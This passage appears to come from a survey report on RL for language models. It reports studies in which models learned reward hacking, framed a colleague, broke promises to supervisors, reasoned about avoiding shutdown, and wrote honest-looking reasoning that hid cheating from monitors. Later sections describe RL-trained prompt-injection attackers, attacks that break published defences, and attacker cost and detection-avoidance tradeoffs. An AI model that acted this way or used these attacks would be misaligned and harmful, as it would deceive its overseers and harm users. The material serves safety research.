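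None of the five reached the 72.6 that DeepSeek got by distillation, but RL was useful as a second step after distillation. The Skywork-OR1 project applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.5 to 69.8.

Several design choices turned out to matter less than the early papers suggested:

| Design choice | What other projects found |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | At least five projects got strong results without it, and two improved with it. When Skywork-OR1 compared the two directly, progress stalled with the penalty. |
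| Extra reward for the right format | In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the model earned the full reward within about 60 steps. Nobody had carefully tested whether it helps. |
| GRPO instead of PPO | Both work. One project found GRPO the weakest of three methods, but trained only on logic puzzles. |
| Leaving out attempts that hit the length limit | DAPO's developers found that it steadied training. Skywork-OR1 saw no benefit in later stages. |

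Most of this evidence comes from comparing projects that differ in many ways at once. Comparisons in which one team changed a single setting and reran the training are more reliable, but the survey found few of them.

Test questions in the training data cast some doubt on the scores. Of the projects that published reasoning examples for models to imitate, only two described removing test questions properly. One of them, Light-R1, found MATH-500 problems in several of the other datasets, including Open-R1's. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems and none from 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on the 2024 exam and 36.0 on the 2025 one. That drop may come partly from memorization and partly from a harder exam, but a model that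 relied mainly on memorization would have done far worse in 2025.

### Models that learn to cheat

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in its own RL environments went on to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. Outsiders couldn't check this because they didn't have Claude's weights or the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute from openly available components. It used DAPO's algorithm and four models: Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss at 20 and 120 billion.

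The researchers trained the models on competitive programming problems whose tests had three deliberate flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, they described the flaws in the instructions and told the model not to exploit them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about exploiting such flaws, and didn't mention the flaws in the instructions. To copy Anthropic's order of training, they had to insert these documents before any post-training. They could do this with Olmo, because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from before post-training, but with gpt-oss they had to start from the finished model.

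All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the flaws. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The average rate of misaligned answers across several tests reached 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of Olmo 7B with the documents, and 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs of Olmo 32B. Most of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In the worst run, the model failed that test 65% of the time and each of the others between 2.5% and 5.5% of the time.

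The researchers could also check whether the RL caused all of the misbehaviour. As a control, they repeated the RL with the flaws disabled, so that the model had the same training but could not cheat. Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned, which makes it less certain that cheating caused its high score. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. They also tested the models after training on the documents but before any RL, and found that the documents alone had made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned. Anthropic had seen no such effect in its own model.

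Changing one setting led to a finding that Anthropic hadn't described. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the Olmo models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. With no penalty, they more often wrote openly about cheating. If this also happens in commercial training, developers who monitor a model's reasoning could miss the cheating. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, so they don't claim to have established a link between the penalty and the misleading reasoning. Because they had released checkpoints, a reader of their post was able to test one of the models with its reasoning deleted. It still cheated in all 20 attempts, which suggests that it had memorized the trick.

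The misalignment rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the researchers dropped two of the original tests and used a stricter judge for the rest. They made these changes because some of the original tests counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned, which is a bigger problem with small models. The researchers released the environments, documents, settings and some checkpoints, but not their training code, which depended on the institute's internal systems. They give instructions for repeating the work with a public training library.

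### Following one run from start to finish

A comparison of a model before and after RL can miss what happened in between. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 published checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same 76 scenarios, designed to make the model reason about such things as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model found such reasoning in 25.0% of answers after fine-tuning, and in 38.2% after a further stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The rate peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of RL and fell to 11.8% by the end.

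The fall from beginning to end is statistically significant, but the percentages depend a good deal on which model judges the answers. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak and 88% at the end. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed to the fall. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model's responses grew longer during RL, so later checkpoints may have reached the limit more often before getting to a decision.

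For closed models, only the developer has such checkpoints. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) could study four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 because OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They wanted to know whether RL had taught the model to do what its grader rewards, even when its developers or users want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what the developers want.

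To separate the motives, the team fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code and its leadership prefers double, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes code the way its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader. The team tested three coding habits and six pairings of grader, users, leadership and EU law, which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all. During the run, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader. Behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

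The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

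This is stronger evidence about frontier training than any of the Olmo experiments, but it comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that customers used. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on o3 or rerun its training with different rewards to see what caused the trend. But they can apply the method to open models, and the Olmo checkpoints would let them use it across a whole training run.

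The o3 trend is compatible with the late decline in Olmo. The o3 study measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants, while the Olmo study measured how often a model reasons about power and self-preservation. A model could become more sensitive to its grader while writing less about avoiding shutdown.

### From small open models to frontier models

Reward hacking occurs at every scale. It appeared in all four models that Golechha and colleagues trained, and Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 result from METR, an independent evaluator, which recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. Some of the effects of reward hacking also appear in larger models. Redwood Research, a safety group, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to cheat on coding tests. After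 this training, Højmark and colleagues measured one coding habit and found that the average shift towards the grader's preference had grown from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Both changes are in the same direction as the trend in o3, but their sizes differ greatly.

An OpenAI experiment on a closed model had mixed results similar to those from the open models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of o3-mini that had learned during RL to cheat on programming tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but it became more deceptive about the tools it had used as training went on, while a comparison model that didn't cheat became less deceptive.

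The main evidence on the other side is Anthropic's finding of broad misalignment in its own models, which the open reproduction found only in some cases. Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their models may have been too small, or three tricks may be so easy to memorize that a model never develops a general habit of cheating. Open models may also have a weaker sense of identity, so that doing bad things doesn't make them behave badly in general. Or something in Anthropic's unpublished training may matter. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. With the tricks described in the instructions and no KL penalty, Olmo 32B was more misaligned than Olmo 7B (6.4% against 4.0%), but with the invented documents it was less misaligned.

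Results often fail to carry over even between open models of similar size, as happened when Qwen and Llama were trained with random rewards. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on different ones. After this training, gpt-oss models cheated more whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models cheated more only when explicitly asked. Results also depend on how capable the model already is. The TMAX recipe improved a 9-billion-parameter agent but did almost nothing for a stronger 27-billion-parameter one.

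Small open models are more useful for showing that something can happen, and which control would reveal its cause, than for predicting how often it will happen in a frontier model. Repeating the experiment on much larger models would be a closer test, but Golechha and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models with more than 500 billion parameters without significant effort.

A laboratory can help outside researchers without opening its pipeline. Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored it and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to uncover the hidden objective. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version, including the model and its datasets, so that others could test their own auditing methods on it. They described it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* on Anthropic's research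 blog.

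## Which costs a released recipe removes

Training a model to a given result costs more than the price of the final run. The whole cost is a sum of five parts:

$$\text{cost} = N \times c + H \times w + D + A + q \times L$$

N is the number of runs, including failures, and c is the price of computing per run. H is the hours of expert work and w is the hourly pay. D is the cost of data and environments. A is the cost of access to a starting model and, for an attacker, to the service under attack. The last part matters only to people doing something forbidden, where q is the chance of detection and L is what they would lose if detected.

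| Part of the cost | Effect of a published recipe |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | Falls, because the user starts from settings that already worked |
| Expert time | Falls, because the user has less to write and less to diagnose |
| Data and environments | Falls if the developer published them and the user wants the same skill |
| Computing for each run | Mostly unchanged, unless the recipe contains a faster method |
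| Access to a model or target | Unchanged |
| Chance of detection | Almost unchanged, though fewer runs leave fewer traces |

How much a released recipe saves on data depends on what the user wants the model to do. Anyone who wants a model that is better at mathematics can use DAPO's 17,000 problems for free. Someone who wants a model to do something else has to build new tasks and a new way to score them.

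### Know-how measured in exam points

DAPO's developers measured what their know-how added. They added one technique at a time to plain GRPO, always starting from the same base model. *DAPO* gives the score on AIME 2024 at each stage:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave cut-off attempts out of the update | 36 | 6 |
| Add Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| Add Soft Overlong Punishment | 41 | 3 |
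| Add token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| Add Dynamic Sampling | 50 | 8 |

The total gain of 20 points equals six more correct answers on a 30-problem exam. Running the plain version for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because its attempts had become nearly identical. Before the last technique was added, the model scored below the 47 points of DeepSeek's own run.

The individual gains are less certain than the total. Each depends on which techniques the team had already added, and three are smaller than the points for a single exam problem. The token-level loss added only one point, but the developers kept it because it made training more stable, so its main benefit may be fewer failed runs.

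The table can't be converted into money, because the paper doesn't report how many runs the team needed to find these techniques or how many chip-hours each run took. The table may also overstate how much keeping the recipe secret would hinder other groups, since Open-Reasoner-Zero succeeded without any of these techniques.

Some of the know-how is about what to monitor during a training run. DAPO's developers found that the final reward on the training problems often had little to do with accuracy on new problems, so they also tracked the length of the answers and how varied the model's choices were. A newcomer who monitored only the reward could pay for days of training after the model had stopped improving.

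### The price of a small run

The computing for a small reasoning run is cheap. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems on four H100 chips, using code based on Open-R1. Each run took about a day, or 96 chip-hours, with standard settings. With a learning rate five times higher and batches a twelfth of the size, a run took about four hours, or 16 chip-hours. Testing each model took another 90 minutes on the same chips.

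In the experiments, the faster settings made ordinary GRPO's accuracy collapse to well below that of the untrained base model, so somebody who copied only those settings would have ended up with a worse model than they started with. Melo and colleagues kept training stable by estimating which tokens would push an update too far and leaving them out, which never removed more than about 8% of the tokens. They published the code, so in this case the recipe does reduce the computing needed for each run, by a factor of about six.

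H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated the same month, lists Amazon's cloud service, AWS, at $5.97. A standard run therefore costs $263 at $2.74 an hour and $573 on AWS. A fast run costs $44 at the lower price and $96 on AWS. Testing adds $16 at the lower price.

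In the budget below, a standard run costs about $280 and a fast one about $60, based on the transaction price and including testing. Expert time costs $100 an hour. The numbers of runs and hours are assumptions, and the budget counts every failed run as a full-length one. The other costs are zero because the model and data are free to download and nobody needs to conceal anything.

| Who trains the model | Runs | Expert hours | Computing | Expert time | Total |
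|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer new to RL, no recipe | 30 | 300 | $8,400 | $30,000 | $38,400 |
| The same programmer with a recipe | 3 | 40 | $840 | $4,000 | $4,840 |
| The same, with the faster method | 3 | 40 | $180 | $4,000 | $4,180 |
| Experienced team, no recipe | 8 | 80 | $2,240 | $8,000 | $10,240 |
| Experienced team with a recipe | 2 | 20 | $560 | $2,000 | $2,560 |

Expert time makes up more than three-quarters of every total. The faster method saves $660, which is less than a day's pay, and renting from AWS would add only about $1,000 to the second row. The recipe would still save money if there were far fewer failures than in the first row. If the programmer needed only 10 runs and 100 hours without a recipe, the total would be $12,800, more than twice the cost with one.

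Training an agent costs somewhat more. The three-day rerun of Endless Terminals would cost roughly $800 at the transaction price. The same group had more trouble with most of the other agent recipes it looked at, so an estimate of three runs and 40 hours may be too low for agents.

### What a recipe doesn't make cheap

Computing is a much larger share of the cost of a big run. In *RLAX*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system Apple built for RL on Google's TPU chips. They trained QwQ-32B, a model that could already reason, on programming contest problems for 12 hours and 48 minutes using 1,024 TPUs. The share of new problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 12.8%.

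The run takes about 13,100 chip-hours. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* lists v5p chips from $4.20 an hour, or about $55,000 for the run. With a flexible start time, the price in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* is $2.10 an hour, or about $27,500. Both totals may be double the true price, because the number in Google's name for a v5p cluster is a count of processor cores, two per chip, and the paper's chip count may be a count of cores too. The likely range for one successful run is therefore $14,000 to $55,000.

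A single run at the top of that range costs $55,000, about as much as 200 of the small ones. A recipe that prevents ten failed runs would save $550,000 at that size and $2,800 at the small size. But the user still has to pay for the successful run, however good the recipe is.

Apple also had to pay to license the contest problems, and after cleaning had 9,096 of them with about 450,000 test cases. Running the model's programs against so many tests on the training machines was too slow and too risky, so the team built a separate service. A reader of the paper can copy the design but would still need the machines and either the licence or another source of problems.

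A recipe's settings don't always carry over to another model. Zhou and colleagues let the trainer use attempts generated by weights up to 32 versions old instead of 16, which cut the average training step from 75 to 45 seconds without reducing how much the model learned per step. In other experiments, with a 3-billion-parameter model and very few examples, using older attempts slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues recommend trial runs before each new kind of training. Someone who adapts a recipe to a new purpose, as most attackers would have to, still has to pay for some failed runs.

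Large numbers of chips can also be hard to find. Early in 2026, all types of chips available to rent without a long contract sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A person who needs four chips for a day can wait until some become available, but renting a thousand usually requires a contract with a provider that knows who the customer is.

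### How the cost falls over time

Chip prices have not fallen steadily. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed close to that level into 2026. The AWS price has risen. An example in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* works out at $3.93 per chip in March 2025, about a third less than the October 2026 price.

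Training a model to a fixed level of performance has become cheaper mainly because it takes fewer chip-hours. This reduction is called algorithmic progress, and it includes better model designs, data and training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

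If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, or by 1.8 or 6.3 at the ends of the interval. If RL improved at the central rate, the small run's 96 chip-hours would fall to 36 after one year and 13 after two. Even on AWS, where the price per chip rose by half between March 2025 and October 2026, that rate would have cut the cost of a fixed result by about two-thirds over the same period.

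The estimate covers only pretraining, though, and a published RL recipe mostly saves money in post-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes post-training by measuring progress in the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year. That figure depends on an assumption about how much extra computing improves a model, which is based on only two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a much wider range, from 3 to 60 times a year.

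Small projects may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save a larger share of the computing in larger runs. A laboratory training at enormous scale would therefore have gained much more than an individual with a few chips, and part of the apparently steady progress would come from growing computing budgets.

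A person can also use the progress to get a better model for the same money. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both the fall in computing needed for a given capability and the rise in capability for a given amount of computing. The rise in capability is probably more important for a wrongdoer with $5,000.

Outsiders benefit from a better training method only when they learn about it, and published recipes are one way they learn. Adding the savings from recipes to the savings from algorithmic progress would therefore count some of the savings twice. The open-weight models that attackers start from also improve, so an attacker who waits gets a better model without any new recipe.

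Training that needs less compute can also be harder to detect. *The Closing Window* points out that governments that monitor large clusters would have to keep lowering their threshold, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer chip were enough, monitoring clusters would no longer work.

### Hosted training and coding agents

A newcomer with a recipe still has to make the software run on several machines. A hosted training service can do this work. Tinker, launched by Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models or train them with RL without managing chips. The customer writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to generate attempts, compute an update or save the weights. The company runs the machines and handles crashes.

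The company then has to fix hanging updates and memory failures. The customer still has to choose the tasks, the scoring and the settings, but a published recipe can supply all three. If the service and the recipe together cut the programmer's 40 hours to 10, the budget would fall from $4,840 to $1,840, before any extra charge for the service. Computing would then be almost half of the cost.

AI coding agents reduce the expert time further. Melo and colleagues already used language models to help with their code in 2025. An agent can now install the software, start a run, read the error messages and fix what went wrong. A complete recipe is especially useful to an agent because it includes a known result, so the agent can keep making changes until its score matches. Someone still needs to check the agent's work. The bug in Search-R1 never caused a crash, so an agent that looked only for error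 messages would have missed it.

A company that runs a hosted training service keeps some control that a recipe's publisher doesn't have. It knows who pays, decides which models to offer, and can read the training examples and the model's attempts. It can also suspend a customer mid-run and keep records for an investigation.

These controls have gaps. If the scoring program runs on the customer's own computer, the company receives the scores but not the rule that produced them. A marketing department or a fraudster could train a model to write persuasive emails, and the text alone may not show which of them did. Tinker's customers can also download the weights they have trained, and the company can't monitor or withdraw them after that.

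A company that only rents out chips knows its customer but normally doesn't inspect what the chips compute. A wrongdoer who worries about detection therefore has a reason to rent bare chips and do the engineering alone, which is the work where a recipe saves the most time. A wrongdoer faces the same choice with coding agents. The provider of a closed agent can refuse a request or report it, while an open-weight agent such as GLM-5.2 can run on the user's own machines, where no provider monitors its use.

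### Who saves what

Zhang criticizes risk assessments that don't state their assumptions about the attacker. The same criticism would apply to a single figure for what a recipe saves. A saving of $33,560, the difference between the first two rows of the budget, could determine whether one person tries at all but make no difference to another.

No row of that table describes a novice with little programming experience. Without a recipe, a novice would probably give up long before spending $38,400. A recipe combined with a hosted service or a coding agent could make a simple run possible, which is a bigger change than any saving in dollars. But novices may not notice when a run has failed without an error message, and they would struggle to design tasks and scoring for a harmful purpose that no published recipe covers. Novices also depend most on services whose owners can see what users are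 doing.

For a skilled individual, a released recipe mainly saves time, cutting the work from 300 hours, or nearly two months full-time, to 40 hours, or one week. The computing for a small run costs less than many people spend on a hobby, so once the expertise is available, the main remaining obstacles are access to a suitable model and the risk of being caught. A run like Apple's is still out of reach for most individuals.

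A criminal group can hire a programmer, and it will compare the cost with the expected profit. A scheme that brings in $20,000 justifies a $4,840 project but not a $38,400 one. The group can also spread the cost by using the same model against many victims. If it uses stolen accounts for computing, expertise makes up an even larger share of what it spends, so a recipe saves a larger share of the total. A group that can buy a finished tool may not need to train anything.

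A well-funded state could save the most money, because it can afford large runs in which each failure costs tens of thousands of dollars. But it would probably have reached the same result without the recipe, some weeks or months later. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a well-funded state, such a programme may have few people who have trained a model with RL, even if it has money and legal protection. Its saving would then be closer to the inexperienced programmer's than to the experienced team's.

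## Attackers trained against deployed models, and defences trained against them

An attacker can use a cheap RL run to train a specialised model to attack a closed service, and the service's developer can run the same kind of training first. Since 2025, companies and academic groups have published results on both such attacks and defences.

### Why passing a fixed test means little

A model that resists every text on a fixed list of attacks may only have learned to recognise phrases that those texts share. Ordinary users rarely expose this weakness because, unlike attackers, they have no reason to look for inputs that differ from the training examples.

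AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates an assistant that handles emails, Slack messages and travel bookings, and plants hostile instructions in the material the assistant reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used it to test OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The benchmark's standard attack text never worked, but an automated search for better wording succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and half of those successes took 58 tries or fewer.

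Reinforcement learning (RL) can automate the search for attacks. An attacking model gets a reward whenever the target does what the attacker wanted, so it becomes more likely to write texts like those that worked, without anyone having to work out why the defence failed. Once trained, the model can also write attacks for new situations, whereas an ordinary search has to start again for each one.

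As in any GRPO training, the attacker model learns nothing if every attempt fails, so a sufficiently robust target can prevent it from ever starting to improve.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published the results of attacking 12 recent defences with methods adjusted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

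| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | 100% |
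| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a second model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

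Most of the percentages measure how often the attack worked across test scenarios. They come from several benchmarks and target models, so they don't show which defence is best.

The team used four kinds of attacker: an algorithm that uses the target's internal calculations, a model trained with RL, an automated search in which a language model keeps rewriting promising texts, and people. It chose the methods it thought most likely to work against each defence, which were RL for four of the 12 and search for the other eight. The search required access to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no training, so an attacker could have broken those eight defences without any training recipe. The RL attacks started from a closed base model with no safety training, which few outsiders could obtain.

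The team collected human attacks through an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It was able to compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries each. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective score favours people, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario while the search had a single run.

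Success rates also vary widely with what they count. In the scenario that tested Spotlighting, only 0.4% of the texts participants submitted worked against GPT-5 Mini at its low reasoning setting. A developer who reported only that figure could make the system look almost secure, even though at least one participant had broken it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, and they didn't try to estimate what an attack would cost. The search seems inexpensive, however, since successful searches took a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the target.

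The detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks, though they can also block legitimate work. Adding the Protect AI detector cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The team left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. An injection can't change a fixed plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But many useful tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads.

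### Attack recipes that anyone can run

In the same month, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presented an RL recipe for training attacker models, with code. The attacker was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained on one machine with Nvidia H200 chips using an open library from Hugging Face. The trained attackers succeeded in 98% of 100 test scenarios against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Before this training, the Llama model had failed in every scenario against both. OpenAI has since replaced both targets with newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about current products.

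The test was also easy for attackers, because the agent had only two tools, one of which the attacker wanted it to use. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, success against GPT-4o fell to 51%. But GPT-4o carried out the same instructions only 63% of the time when the researchers gave them openly, as if they came from the user, so the attack came fairly close to the highest score it could have reached.

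Other groups soon published their own recipes. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer used RL to break the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, on which standard attack texts failed completely. Attack code was already plentiful by then. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, lists 34 attack methods, 28 of them with public code.

By mid-2026, however, the best published RL recipes failed against some new models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested two of these recipes, including the one by Wen and colleagues, on GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released that year. Neither recipe succeeded once. The attacking model failed every time at the start of training, so it had no successes to learn from.

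Yin and colleagues then developed a recipe that overcame this problem, and they published their code in September. Their attacking model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and had open weights. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 cases in which an agent does shopping, software or everyday tasks. The results below all come from one attacking model, which the team had trained against Luna and Terra but none of the others:

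| Target | Single attempts that succeeded | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

These averages may be somewhat high because the test included the software tasks used in training. On the shopping tasks, which were not used in training, the attacking model succeeded within ten attempts in 31.7% of cases against Terra and 15.0% against GPT-6 Luna. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, the figure for Terra was 29.9%. Much of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but attacks are likely to succeed less often on a real product than on the training tasks.

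### What an attack still costs

Even with a published recipe, an attacker still needs access to the target and still risks detection.

The attacking model has to query its target throughout training. With the settings that Wen and colleagues report, one run would take about 99,000 attempts. At an assumed price of one cent per response, the queries would cost about $1,000, more than three times the $280 budgeted earlier for a small reasoning run. Querying a large agent that reads long documents would cost more per response.

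The provider can see those queries. If it recognised one attack in 10,000 and closed the account each time, the attacker would lose about ten accounts in a run of that size. Wen and colleagues warn that so many hostile queries could lead to a ban, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Yin and colleagues did all their work through ordinary public access, under the providers' terms of use, so large numbers of attack queries don't always end an experiment, though a criminal has more to lose from an investigation than a university group does.

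In 2025, attacking models trained only against a downloadable model did badly against commercial ones. Wen and colleagues trained one solely against Llama 3.1 8B. It broke that model every time, but it succeeded 13% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and never against GPT-4o or GPT-5. Attackers at that time therefore generally had to query a commercial model to learn how to break one.

When the provider updates the target, the attacker may have to train again. The attacking model that broke GPT-4o in 98% of scenarios succeeded in only 1% against GPT-5. But an update doesn't always have such a large effect. Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model further against Muse Spark 1.2, after which it succeeded in 82.3% of cases within ten attempts. Meta then released version 1.3, which it said was more resistant to prompt injection. The same attacking model, with no more training, still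 succeeded in 73.9% of cases.

Real targets also require more preparation than benchmarks. A benchmark automatically checks whether an attack worked, but someone who sends a malicious message to a company's email assistant gets no such feedback. The attacker needs a realistic copy of the system to practise on, or some other way to observe the result. The real system may also have safeguards outside the model, such as a filter or a rule that a person must approve payments. But the attacker only has to pay to train the attacking model once and can then use it against many victims.

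### GPT-Red

Developers have responded to adaptive attacks by training models against new attacks generated during training. Nasr and colleagues draw the lesson from earlier research on image recognition, where only this method produced real resistance and training against a fixed set of attacks failed. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agents, describes combining automated attacks with adversarial training as common practice in industry and research.

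The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

A round of training begins with an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question on the web. The training system chooses something an outsider could plausibly alter, such as a single search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything an outsider couldn't. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Both then learn from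 the result.

As the defenders become resistant to one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In smaller experiments, OpenAI found that an attacker trained alone became good at breaking its own target but did worse against others. Defenders also became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used roughly as much computing as it had for the RL training of its recent commercial models. It calls this the largest published RL run for safety, but doesn't give the number of chip-hours. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-hours for a separate effort, an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. If one H100 does the work of three A100s, that equals about 233,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $640,000 at the October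 2026 transaction price. This is about 2,400 times the computing used in the small reasoning run in the earlier budget.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red could practise against the target. People succeeded in every scenario of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, but Nasr and colleagues used different targets and scenarios, and counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's higher success rate doesn't make it better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never considers.

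GPT-Red also worked outside simulations. The company Andon Labs had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that took orders through Slack. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The company had done the same with earlier versions of GPT-Red for several previous models. Its tests of GPT-5.6 gave these results:

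| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work kept out of training | The model resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
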